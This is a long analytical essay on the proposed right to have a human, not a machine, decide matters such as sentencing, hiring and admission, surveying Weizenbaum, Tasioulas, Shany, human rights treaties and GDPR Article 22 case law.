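# The right to a human decision and which decisions it should cover

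## What the right is and why its scope is hard to settle

The right to a human decision is a proposed right to have a human, not a machine, make certain decisions about a person. Interest in it has grown as computer systems have begun to rank job applicants and estimate whether defendants on bail will offend again. Few of its defenders want it to cover every decision. If a court let a computer program sentence a burglar to four years in prison, many people would say that the court had wronged the burglar, even if the sentence was correct. Few would say the same of a driver who waits a minute at an automatic traffic light. Settling the scope of the right requires explaining what separates these two cases.

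A prison sentence differs from a red light in too many ways. Prison takes years of a person's life, while a red light takes a minute. The sentence is a judgment of what one particular person did, whereas the light treats all cars alike. A judge usually has a range of sentences to choose from, and a sentence carries public blame. Any of these differences could be the one that matters, and comparing the two cases cannot show which, because all the differences point the same way. Only in intermediate cases are some of the differences present without the others. A university that rejects someone has judged that applicant in particular, but the harm may be slight if another university accepts them. The dispute is therefore mostly about scope, the range of decisions to which the right applies.

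John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher and the first director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, also finds it difficult to settle which decisions the right covers. In a 2023 interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the interviewer took the right to mean that a human would review an AI system's decision. Tasioulas replied that it is primarily a right to have a human make the decision, and that "the devil is in the detail" of which decisions it covers. He observed that many people would recoil from an AI system setting their prison sentence, then asked whether that reaction is justified and whether a right is what justifies it. The second question matters because one can object to a machine judge simply on the ground that it would judge badly. Tasioulas wants the right to hold even if the machine judged well. He pointed out that people support trial by jury even if a panel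 of experts would reach better verdicts.

### Weizenbaum's claim

In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture at Windsor Castle, Tasioulas (2023) presents the right as one version of a thesis that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, put forward in the 1970s. In the previous decade Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's last remark into a question. He thought of it as close to a parody, but users confided in it, and articles in medical journals suggested that clinics might treat hundreds of patients at once with improved versions. According to Tasioulas, this alarmed Weizenbaum and shaped his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Weizenbaum's primary question there was "whether there are objectives that are not properly assignable to machines", and he had no patience with guesses about what computers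 would one day be able to do.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments but "ought not be given such tasks", because even their correct decisions rest "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in David Berry's *The Limits of Computation*). This argument applies however good computers become. Another argument from the book, quoted in The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, depends on their present limits. It holds that since nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". That objection would lapse once engineers made computers wise. If the right is to outlast better machines, its defenders need an argument of the first kind.

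Weizenbaum was less helpful on which decisions should be left to humans. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarized the book's argument in three steps. It is wrong to have people treated as less than whole persons. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever no language can describe. It is therefore wrong to make computers perform tasks that call for understanding and empathy. Buchanan, a computer scientist, doubted that the first premise was as simple as it looked. He replied that it is sometimes better to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. A returning officer who counts a ballot without caring who cast it does the voter no wrong.

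Weizenbaum also proposed two criteria for the computer projects that scientists should renounce. One was that the thought of the project ought to disgust any civilized person. The other was that the project would have irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee. His example of the second was automatic speech recognition, which is now an ordinary feature of telephones. Stephen Downes, a commentator on technology, finds this part of the argument weaker than its general plea for moral limits on science, and he seems right.

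Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarizes a more promising lead, the book's distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is computation, which a programmer can ultimately write down. Choosing takes judgment, which can weigh things that can't be quantified, such as emotions. A right to a human decision wherever judgment is needed would probably be too broad, though. Picking the winner of a village flower show takes judgment, and it would be odd to say that the growers have a right to a human judge.

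### How a machine decision works

A machine decision here means a decision about a person that an automated system makes without any human weighing that person's case. For example, an employer might receive 2,000 applications for a job and use a program that scores each one from 0 to 100 and rejects everyone below 60. A woman who scores 59 gets a rejection email, and nobody at the firm has looked at her application.

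Her score could come from an older, rule-based kind of program. A programmer has written rules such as 20 points for a relevant degree and 5 for each year of experience, and anyone who has the rules can work out why she got 59. Most current systems use machine learning instead. The developers supply the files of past applicants and some measure of how each turned out, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its scores closely fit those results. It then scores new applicants by the patterns it has found, which even the developers may be unable to explain. Both kinds of program are algorithms, which Tasioulas defines as procedures whose every step is precisely determined, so that running them requires no judgment.

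People chose the training data, the measure of success and the cut-off of 60, but those choices were about applicants in general, and nobody made one about the woman with 59 points. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, accepts that designers bear responsibility for their system but distinguishes this from taking responsibility for a decision in a particular case. A human decision, then, is one in which a person with authority to decide either way weighs the case and takes responsibility for the outcome.

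Newer systems look less mechanical. A language model, the type of program behind chatbots, can read the whole file, including the covering letter, and write a courteous paragraph of reasons for the rejection. If nobody weighed the woman's case, an automated system still rejected her, and the polished reasons make that harder for her to notice. Courts have begun to use AI as well. *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* (Farooqui, 2026) describes them using it for legal research, to predict outcomes and, increasingly, to assist or guide judges.

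### Exclusion, opt-out and review

Tasioulas's lecture contains three possible answers to what this applicant may demand if she has a right to a human decision. Under *exclusion*, the strictest, machines may not decide at all, so the employer must not let the program reject anyone. Under an *opt-out*, the employer may use the program, but the applicant may ask for a human to decide instead. Under *review*, the program may reject her, and she may then have a human reconsider the rejection.

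The last of these seems to conflict with the interview, where Tasioulas denied that the right was a right to appeal. One way to reconcile the two is to read review as a fallback, the most a person can claim where the stronger forms would burden everyone else too much. Review is the weakest of the three for the person concerned, who has already lost and has to make the effort to complain.

Exclusion is odd in that it applies whatever the person wants. A defendant who thinks the local judges are prejudiced might much prefer to have a program decide her case, and exclusion would deny her that in the name of her own right. People can usually waive their rights, but they arguably cannot waive some, such as the right not to be a slave. A defender of exclusion has to show that the right to a human judge is also one that people cannot waive.

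The question of scope arises separately for each form of the right. Someone could consistently hold that machines must never send anyone to prison, that job applicants may opt out of automated decisions, and that a motorist with a parking fine can expect only human review. Official endorsements of the right tend to obscure these distinctions. *The right to human decision* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed some version. However, the international lawyer Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), found that the texts differ over which decisions they cover, how much a human must do, and whether the person gets a ban, an opt-out or an appeal.

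### What it takes to be a right

"Right" here can mean a moral right, a legal right or a human right. A moral right is a claim that a person has whether or not any law grants it. A legal right is one that a legislature, a court or a treaty created, and the usual example in this field is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A human right is one that everybody has simply by being human. Shany explains that in international law such a right is universal, nobody can lose it through status or conduct, and it places duties on states, including a duty to protect people from companies. States may still place some limits on most human rights for the sake of other people's rights or important public interests.

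Legal and moral rights do not always coincide. A legislature might give bank customers a legal right to speak to a person without supposing that human dignity demands it, and there may be moral rights that no statute contains. Tasioulas's lecture is about the moral case for recognizing a human right, and he does not count every reason for preferring a human as part of that case. He says, for example, that a man who lets ChatGPT run his love life may be unromantic, even perverse, but has not necessarily violated anyone's human rights.

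Establishing a right takes more than a good reason, and the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh sets out what is needed in *The Right to Explanation*. Following T. M. Scanlon, she treats rights as limits on the discretion of people and institutions. These limits need justification because they burden decision-makers and sometimes third parties. They must protect a morally weighty and widespread interest against a standing threat rather than a freak event, and do so better than the alternatives would. The burden must also be tolerable, by which Vredenburgh means that one could justify the arrangement to each person, so that nobody could reasonably reject it.

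Vredenburgh's own example is the Washington, D.C. school system, which in 2009 introduced IMPACT, a complex and proprietary model for evaluating teachers, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Vredenburgh argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to present their interests to those in charge, plan by the rules and contest mistakes. In her view, people have a right to explanations because explanations protect this interest, which opaque institutions constantly threaten.

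If the claimed right is to a human decision rather than an explanation, the condition about alternatives is the hardest to meet. If the teachers only needed to know the rule and correct errors, a machine with clear explanations and a way to fix its mistakes might have served them just as well. Anyone who claims a right to a human decision therefore has to name an interest that explanation, accuracy and fair treatment together would not protect.

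Cost also makes the right's scope hard to settle. Courts already provide a human to decide each prison sentence, but providing one for each of 2,000 job applications would add expense. Even in court, relying on human judges contributes to delays for people waiting for their cases to be heard. Tasioulas reports that India has a backlog of some 30 million cases, and he counts such delays among the best reasons for considering AI judges.

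### What an account of scope has to do

Tasioulas says that anyone who defends the right must give a "principled account" of which decisions it covers and show why existing rights are not enough. Such an account must identify a feature that prison sentences have and traffic lights lack, and that helps explain why a human should decide. Weizenbaum's appeal to disgust does not meet this requirement, because he reports a reaction without showing what justifies it.

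The account must also settle cases that its author never considered, which a list can't do. Nobody could work out from "killing, prison, hiring, firing and university admission" whether the right covers parole, child custody or a bank's refusal of a mortgage. "Important decisions" is hardly better, because people who disagree about whether the right covers hiring will also disagree about whether hiring is important in the relevant way.

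A real reason for the right, however, may apply to more decisions than its defenders want. A speaker at an Oxford University talk listed on OxTalks considered three grounds for the right, which were human dignity, the wish to be judged by an agent who can grasp and explain moral reasons, and democratic values. The speaker thought the right could be justified but warned that a justification "may give us considerably more than we bargained for". If scoring defendants by machine violates their dignity, it is not obvious why scoring borrowers by machine would not. Defenders then have to accept the wider scope or find a narrower reason.

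Tasioulas suggests a less demanding view, on which the right may partly be a right to live in a society that leaves enough consequential decisions to humans, with each society largely free to choose which. Two countries could then reserve different decisions for humans and both respect the right. This view has some merit, but "enough" and "consequential" need a principle behind them as much as any list of decisions does. A prisoner sentenced by a machine would also have little reason to be satisfied that humans still decided university admissions.

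The test cases are the five decisions that Tasioulas names. Most people who accept the right would apply it to the gravest of them and argue about the rest. A decision about life determines whether a person dies, as when a weapon system selects a human target and fires. Imprisonment takes away someone's liberty as punishment, usually for a term that a judge sets within legal limits. Hiring gives one applicant a job that others also wanted. Firing takes away a job that someone already has, and often their income. University admission allocates a limited number of places based on estimates of each applicant's merit or promise.

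## Whether existing human rights already cover these decisions

Tasioulas asks defenders of a right to a human decision to show that existing rights are not enough. One way is to imagine a decision whose only possible fault is that a machine made it. Suppose the program that rejected the applicant with 59 points broke no law, measured her abilities accurately and did not discriminate by sex or race, and that she received the real reasons for the decision and could appeal. She might still object that no human being had considered her. If that objection is sound and no existing right covers it, human rights law has a gap.

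The argument for a gap has four premises:

1. A machine decision can be lawful, accurate, unbiased, explained and open to appeal.
2. Such a decision breaks no existing human right.
3. Some people who receive such a decision still have a justified complaint.
4. Only a new right can meet that complaint.

The last premise is easy to overlook. Some justified complaints don't call for a human right, and courts can sometimes extend an existing right to cover a new kind of wrong.

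Simple systems, at least, can have all five virtues, of which explanation is the hardest to achieve. In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, a white paper for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Shany (2025) calls for explanations that a layperson can follow and that reflect the system's actual reasons, but accepts that sophisticated systems may not yet be able to provide them. A rule-based program can, and one clear example is enough for the argument.

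The promise of an appeal is more ambiguous. If a person at the firm hears the appeal, the applicant already has a right to review and can complain only that a person did not make the first decision. The argument that existing rights leave a gap is strongest if another program hears the appeal, because then no human ever considers her case.

### The existing rights one by one

Most of the relevant rights come from two treaties that the United Nations adopted in 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights deals with life, liberty, trials, discrimination and privacy. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights deals with work and education.

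The right to life provides that "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." Lawyers usually call a killing arbitrary if it has no legal basis, or if it was unnecessary or disproportionate. A killing chosen by a machine could in principle be lawful, necessary and proportionate, though what those conditions require in war is harder to settle. Reading "arbitrarily" to cover every killing that no person chose would rule out such decisions by machines, but it assumes what the defender of a right to a human decision has to prove, that a human choice matters in itself. The death penalty is a partial exception, because anyone under a death sentence may "seek pardon or commutation", and it would be strange to ask a program for mercy.

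The right to liberty forbids "arbitrary arrest or detention", and the word "arbitrary" raises the same difficulty here. The right also requires the police to bring anyone they arrest on a criminal charge "promptly before a judge or other officer". In 1966 that judge or officer could only have been a person. But this rule governs the first days of custody, not the sentence.

For a criminal sentence, the nearest right is the right to a fair hearing by a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The word "tribunal" does not make clear whether it must be human. In 2007 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, described a tribunal as any body, whatever its name, that is established by law and independent of the government and the legislature. A computer that parliament had set up and ministers could not tamper with might fit that description. The European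 Court of Human Rights, however, held in 2020 that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen for their technical competence and moral integrity. A program might be competent, but it is hard to see what moral integrity would mean for a program. The case was about how Iceland had appointed its appeal judges, though, so the court had no reason to consider machines.

The drafters of the covenant surely took human judges for granted. They also took paper files for granted, and nobody thinks that electronic files make a trial unfair, so a defender of human judges has to explain why replacing the judge is different from replacing the paper. Still, existing law comes closest to requiring a human here, and Shany accepts in the white paper that human involvement may be part of due process in legal proceedings. A court that wanted to keep machines from passing sentence could hold that "tribunal" means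 people.

The ban on discrimination gives people a great deal of protection against bad automated decisions. It covers the hiring program Amazon developed, which gave women lower scores than equally qualified men. It does not protect people from a program that treats everyone alike, and it would be a reason to use a program that was less biased than human recruiters.

Privacy looks more promising, because scoring people means processing their personal data. The covenant forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy, and European law has similar protections. *How far can you go?* (Shany, 2025) describes an attempt to use them in *Schufa*, a case about credit scores before the European Union's top court. The Advocate General, who advises the court, linked Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to the fundamental rights to private life and data protection, but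 the judges ruled in December 2023 without invoking those rights. Shany thinks the link is weak anyway, because replacing a human with an algorithm does not make a decision more intrusive. He does not add that it could make the decision less intrusive, since a shy applicant may well prefer a program to a stranger reading her file.

The right to work in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights includes "the opportunity to gain his living by work which he freely chooses or accepts". The UN committee responsible for the covenant interprets this as protecting people from unfair dismissal but not entitling them to a job. Existing law therefore protects dismissed workers more than rejected applicants. Even for dismissed workers, it mainly requires the employer to have a good reason and follow a fair procedure, and a decision made by a machine could meet both requirements.

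The right to education requires states to make higher education "equally accessible to all, on the basis of capacity". If a computer program measured capacity better than admissions tutors do, this wording would favor the program. Shany similarly suggests that patients might demand AI systems under their existing right to the highest attainable standard of health.

That leaves the right to "an effective remedy", which Shany describes as a secondary right, meaning that it applies only when someone has violated another right. If the perfect machine decision violates no other right, the right to a remedy does not guarantee that somebody will listen.

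| Decision | Nearest existing right | What the right leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | Life | Whether a killing is arbitrary because no person chose it |
| Imprisonment | Fair trial, with liberty | Whether a tribunal must consist of human beings |
| Hiring | Non-discrimination, with work | A fair rejection that no person considered |
| Firing | Work | A dismissal for a good reason that no person weighed |
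| University admission | Education | Who or what should measure capacity |

The treaties bind states directly but bind private employers and universities only through states. This leaves a wide gap in hiring and admission, where people disagree most about whether anyone is owed a human decision. Existing law may already be enough for imprisonment, where nearly all defenders of the right agree. Killing outside the courts doesn't fit this pattern, because it is the gravest decision and the treaties still leave it open.

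### The complaint that remains

So the premise that no existing right is violated is well supported, except perhaps in court. The next question is whether the applicant still has a valid complaint.

In *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, Shany says the remaining complaint is partly about rank. Someone who decides another person's fate has power over that person, so letting machines decide may suggest that machines rank above human beings. He also mentions the worry that an algorithm deals with a "data shadow", a collection of facts about someone, rather than the person. The covenant's ban on "inhuman or degrading treatment" seems to fit these complaints, but Shany acknowledges in the white paper that lawyers have not so far treated it as a basis for a right to be treated by humans.

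The employer could apply the same rule without a computer. A clerk could add up each applicant's points by hand and, on the firm's orders, reject everyone below 60. An applicant with 59 points would be no better off, and the clerk would have judged her only by her data, as the program did. If she has the same complaint against the clerk, then she is objecting to rigid rules, not to machines. A defender of the right to a human decision could answer that the clerk might at least have noticed something odd in her file and taken it to a manager. That is a fair answer, but the complaint then depends on what humans can do for an applicant, and the fact that a machine decided does not show this by itself.

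Shany concedes that many people might prefer a machine, and that not every preference deserves to become a right. The claim that people still have a justified complaint is therefore plausible but unproven. Proving it requires a moral argument, which a survey of treaties cannot provide.

Even a sound complaint might not need a new right, because courts often extend existing ones. Shany notes in *How far can you go?* that courts and human rights bodies have read protection from air pollution into the right to privacy in the home, and protection for conscientious objectors into freedom of conscience. Lawyers call this *dynamic interpretation*. He thinks it is limited by the treaty's words, its drafters' intentions and the legitimate expectations of the states that joined it. He argues that reading in a right to a human decision would strain all three limits, because the treaties do not mention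 such decisions and their drafters never considered how people should deal with AI.

His point about the drafters needs slight qualification. According to *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, Norway was already using "fully automated legal decision-making" to calculate benefits in 1972, four years before the covenant on civil and political rights came into force. Governments of the time could therefore have known that machines were able to decide some cases. But calculating a benefit from fixed rules is very different from choosing a prison sentence, so the example does not show that anyone had considered the cases that now cause most concern.

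Shany's other objection to stretching existing rights is more practical. The right to privacy already covers police searches, reputation, forced evictions and personal data, among other things. He calls such a right a "mega-human right" and argues that it combines rules with quite different purposes, which makes it hard for courts to interpret and for officials to monitor. Adding human decisions would make this worse. The objection is persuasive for privacy, but it has less force against reading "tribunal" to mean a human tribunal, since that would only keep the word's usual meaning.

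### Shany's case for a new human right

In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) examined how advocates and lawmakers had justified new human rights and whether the right to a human decision fitted the pattern. He identified three kinds of justification: moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support.

In a summary of the article, Shany lists the moral claims that lawmakers have made for the right. They argue that automated decisions may be arbitrary or discriminatory, may lack democratic legitimacy, and may leave nobody accountable. They also argue that the people concerned cannot take part in these decisions, and that machines without empathy offend human dignity. The objections about arbitrariness and discrimination would not apply to a perfect machine, whose decisions were unbiased, explained and open to appeal. The objection about dignity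 would still apply, and perhaps those about participation and democratic legitimacy would too.

The analysis of the problem weighs the costs and benefits of introducing a right. Lawmakers have pointed to how quickly AI is spreading into new areas of life and to its uncertain effects. They worry particularly about facial recognition by the police and predictive systems in the courts. These are good reasons to regulate, but it is less clear that they are reasons to create a right, since a government could respond to uncertain effects by testing systems before anyone uses them.

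Shany admitted that broad political support was the weakest part of the case. Lawmakers did not usually claim to have it. He expected this to change because laws containing some version of the right were spreading through richer and poorer countries. He concluded that the right was "well on its way" to recognition. Two years later, Shany found further support in new laws, including an Italian statute of 2025 that leaves responsibility for judicial decisions with the judge. But the experts he consulted for the white paper broadly agreed that a global treaty was unlikely, and that any treaty states adopted would probably be weak. The United States had also abandoned the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, one of the documents he had relied on in 2023.

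Shany calls his criteria mostly descriptive. They can help predict whether lawyers will come to accept a right, but they can't show whether that right is good. Governments might all agree on a bad right or ignore a good one, so his moral claims need separate arguments.

In the white paper, Shany proposes seven rights for an international AI bill of human rights, including a right to "a human decision and a human-to-human interaction". He wants states or other bodies to adopt the bill first as *soft law*, a non-binding text that may influence courts and later treaties. The right would apply to decisions with significant consequences, such as those about immigration status, welfare benefits, job applications, promotions, credit and medical treatment. It would also apply to a machine's recommendation if people routinely follow it, but not to trivial matters such as the contents of a social media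 feed.

Shany bases the right on a person's choice to opt out of a machine decision or challenge it before a human. He would allow automation for routine matters such as parking tickets, though he suggests that this may be acceptable only if people can appeal effectively. In criminal cases and life-and-death healthcare decisions, he would not leave everything to an algorithm, even with the person's consent. His proposal thus combines all three forms of the right, with something close to exclusion for the gravest decisions. Governments could still limit the right, as they can most human rights, if the limit was necessary and proportionate.

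This is more definite than most official statements, but it has two problems. First, "significant" is not obviously a better guide to scope than "important", and Shany gives examples rather than a principle. Second, he allows that effective human oversight or an accessible appeal to a human may satisfy the right. If so, a job applicant rejected by a program has received everything the new right promises her once a manager hears her appeal. Existing procedures could provide that in many workplaces, which is roughly what his opponents say.

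### The case for enforcing existing law

In *The questionable necessity of a new human right*, an article in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology*, the lawyers Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Elena Abrusci question whether anyone needs the proposed right to a human decision, given the rules that already apply to automated decisions. In *AI*, a short piece for The Conversation, they name three bodies of existing law that protect people: data protection, non-discrimination and human rights.

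Part of their argument is that negotiating a new right takes time and money, that lawyers may then need decades to work out what it means in practice, and that it might make little difference to how companies design their systems. Meanwhile, existing law goes unenforced. They would make impact assessments, human supervision and a complaints process compulsory, with a well-funded body to oversee them. A companion article, *Automated Decision-Making and the Challenge of Implementing Existing Laws* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Abrusci, 2023), describes the supposed need for new substantive rules as "questionable at best, and distracting at worst".

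Their argument is strong for the harms people suffer now. They cite biased hiring software, judges who accept a program's mistakes and systems whose conclusions nobody can explain. The dismissed Washington teachers suffered a similar kind of harm, and would have gained little from waiting for diplomats to agree on a new human right.

But in all these cases something has gone wrong with the decision, while the argument for a gap concerns decisions made without error. Better enforcement cannot help an applicant who objects to being rejected by a program that made no mistake. Human supervision might not help her either, because one person can supervise a system that rejects thousands of people without weighing any of their applications. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Abrusci need to show either that her complaint is unjustified or that an existing right covers it, and pointing to poor enforcement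 does not establish either claim.

The claim that existing law is enough means different things in different countries. In the European Union, Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people a qualified right against fully automated decisions, so the claim is partly that Europeans already have the right to a human decision under ordinary law. In a country without such a statute, the claim has to rest on general rights such as privacy and fair trial, which cover much less.

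In *The Rights We Have Are Always On*, a study funded by the Austrian foreign ministry, Kettemann and Böck (2024) take a firmer line and call demands for new human rights "misguided". They want courts and governments to interpret existing rights in light of new technology and apply them to companies as well as states. Applying them to companies would help with hiring and private universities, where the treaties' focus on states is a weakness. It would not settle whether an unbiased rejection by a machine violates a right, because a company can only respect a right once somebody has decided what that right includes.

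### Whether new rights devalue old ones

Opponents of new human rights often warn of "rights inflation". Human rights get much of their force from being few and fundamental, so a government accused of violating one has to take the charge seriously. If the list grows to include every reasonable demand on a company or an official, governments may take such accusations less seriously. Shany also reports a fear that calling for a new right may look like an admission that existing rights do not apply to AI, which a government or company could exploit during the years before anyone adopts the new right.

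The second fear seems manageable because campaigners can argue that existing rights cover biased or unexplained decisions and still ask for more, just as lawyers plead alternative grounds. Shany also points out a risk in keeping quiet. As new treaties become harder to agree on, people insist more strongly that the old ones are sufficient, which makes a new treaty even less likely.

The worry about rights inflation is more serious, but refusing to add new rights does not prevent it. If judges keep reading new protections into the right to privacy, that right expands even though the number of rights stays the same. Shany prefers that elected, representative bodies decide openly what to add, and he is probably right that this is more legitimate than leaving it to judges. Those bodies would also have to decide how far a right to a human decision should reach. If it covered parking fines as well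 as prison sentences, it would need so many exceptions that officials would get used to making them, and a prisoner who relied on the right would have good reason to object.

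## Where data protection and AI laws draw the line

Legislators restricted machine decisions in ordinary statutes decades before Shany proposed a new human right. France passed an early example in January 1978, after a public outcry over a government plan to link citizens' files through a single identification number. Article 2 of its law on data processing, files and liberties barred courts from basing decisions that assess human behavior on an automated profile of someone's personality. Officials and private bodies could use such a profile for these decisions, but not as their only basis.

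French law drew the line by the kind of judgment a decision required. A program could calculate a pension of any size from salary and years of service, because the calculation didn't assess anyone's behavior. The rule for courts was stricter than most later ones, since a judge could not use the profile even as one factor among several. On its face, that rule would keep a judge from relying on a program that estimates whether a defendant will offend again.

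The European Union's data protection directive of 1995 extended a version of the rule to every member state and added a second condition. Under its Article 15, the decision had to produce legal effects or significantly affect the person. It also had to rest solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects, "such as his performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability, conduct". The European Commission had explained in 1992 that a sophisticated program's output looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. The worry is reasonable, but a rule about *solely* automated decisions does little to address it, because an official who gives the output too much weight is still involved in the decision.

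Member states also disagreed about what kind of right the directive created. Britain's 1998 statute provided an opt-out, which required people to write to an organization and ask it not to make decisions about them by computer. This helped only those who knew that the organization was making decisions that way.

### Article 22, phrase by phrase

The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The processing no longer has to evaluate personal aspects, and profiling, the automated assessment of someone's characteristics, is now only an example of the processing covered. Over forty years, the test had shifted from what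 a decision judges to its effect on the person.

The usual rationale for Article 22 has not changed in the same way. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, describes the article as protecting people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision" and connects it with human dignity. That rationale seems to apply to decisions with small effects as well as large ones, so either the rationale is incomplete or the article covers too little.

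The word *solely* excludes any decision in which a human plays a real part, even a small one. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalized in 2018 try to stop companies from exploiting this. Under the guidelines, an employee who routinely approves the program's output does not count as human involvement, because the person must have the authority and competence to change the result.

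*Legal effects* are changes to someone's rights or legal status. The guidelines give the examples of ending a contract, refusing a welfare benefit and denying citizenship. The change can be of any size, so a €20 parking fine issued by a computer meets this part of the test, as a deportation order does. A red light also puts a driver under a legal duty to stop, but the GDPR doesn't cover ordinary traffic lights because they process no personal data. That limit is sensible for a data protection law, but it would be a strange reason to conclude that drivers aren't wronged when a machine directs them.

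The phrase *similarly significantly affects* covers decisions that don't change a person's legal rights but matter about as much. The GDPR's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The guidelines add that the effect should be important enough to deserve attention, for instance because it lasts a long time or excludes someone from something, and they give university admission as an example. But they contain little that would settle whether a rejection by one of six universities is significant.

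Article 22 makes exceptions for machine decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by statute, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state a view and contest the decision. A statute that authorizes machine decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require these to include human intervention.

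The guidelines illustrate the contract exception with a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically sift them by hand. By this reasoning, an applicant's right to a human decision depends partly on how many other people applied. The firm with 2,000 applications might or might not qualify for the exception. The woman with 59 points has the same interest in the job either way, so the exception reflects the burden on the employer rather than the strength of her claim.

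Consent has to be free. An applicant whose only alternative is to withdraw has not freely agreed, which is why European regulators are generally skeptical of consent at work. Where people do have a choice, the consent exception lets them accept an automated decision, whereas an outright ban would force them to have a human one.

### When a score is the decision

Many organizations buy scores from other companies and then make the final decision themselves. The leading case, *SCHUFA*, concerned a German credit agency of that name. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving SCHUFA's assessment of her. When she asked the agency how it had scored her, it described its methods in general terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

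The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to answer her properly, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the agency as well as the lender.

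The court also settled the disagreement about what form the right takes. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note on the case by the law firm Bristows, Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. But once the contract or consent exception applies, the person is left mostly with a right to review.

The court gave no figure for "strongly". A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores presumably draws strongly on the scores. A lender that also considers salaries and savings, and refuses 60, is harder to classify. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* reports that the court left the German judges to establish whether the score had played a determining role and, if so, whether an exception applied and SCHUFA had met its conditions.

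It is also unclear how far the ruling extends to a single firm whose manager signs off on its own program's recommendations. The wording seems to fit, since the manager draws strongly on the score. But the court reasoned partly that two companies could each leave responsibility to the other, and a single firm has no second company to leave it to.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the same court considered what people may learn about such a score. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the credit agency claimed a trade secret, a regulator or court had to weigh its interest against hers. The case rested on the premise that Article 22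 covered the refusal, which suggests that even being denied a €10 phone contract can count as a significant effect.

### The five decisions under Article 22

The GDPR does not apply to national security or to the member states' common foreign and security policy, so military targeting generally falls outside it. Article 22 would otherwise seem to cover a weapon that identifies a person by face and fires, since the weapon processes personal data to make a decision that kills someone. The EU's legislators left defense out because it is largely a matter for national governments, not because they concluded that soldiers and civilians have a weaker claim to a human decision than loan applicants.

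Imprisonment is outside the GDPR too, because the regulation excludes work on crime by police, prosecutors and other authorities. The best-known legal right to a human decision therefore does not cover the two gravest decisions on the list. A parallel directive has a similar rule for criminal justice authorities, but national statutes can override it.

Hiring decisions are covered, so an employer whose program rejects applicants without human involvement needs one of the exceptions, most likely the one for contracts. If the employer instead puts a recruiter at the end of the process, the applicant has to show that the recruiter's involvement was only a formality or that the score effectively settled the outcome, and she will rarely have the evidence to do so.

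Firing someone has a clear legal effect because it ends a contract. An employer would also struggle to show that automated dismissal was necessary for performing the contract it was ending. Article 22 therefore applies most strongly here, although it could still cease to apply if a manager signed off on the dismissal. A separate EU directive gives gig workers more specific protection.

The rules for university admission depend largely on who runs the university. A private university might rely on the contract exception, as an employer would. A public one is more likely to act under a statute, and the legislature could authorize a computer to allocate places and choose the safeguards itself. The applicant might then have a weaker claim to human intervention than someone refused a credit card.

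### Five other designs

Other laws and official texts select decisions differently and give people different things.

| Text | Decisions covered | What it provides for |
|---|---|---|
| Convention 108+ (2018) | Solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone | Consideration of the person's views |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019) | Federal administrative decisions, in four levels of impact | A human final decision at the two higher levels |
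| China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Automated decisions with a major influence on a person's rights and interests | An explanation and a right to refuse |
| US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) | Systems that could meaningfully affect rights, opportunities or access to services | An opt-out "where appropriate", and human help with problems |
| EU AI Act (2024) | A list of high-risk uses | Human oversight of the system |

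Canada's directive is the clearest attempt to match the requirement to the stakes. Officials answer a set of questions about a planned system, including how it could affect people's rights, health and finances and how reversible those effects would be. The answers produce a percentage score. A system that scores 50% or less (Levels I and II) may decide without a human, but above that (Levels III and IV) a human must make the final decision.

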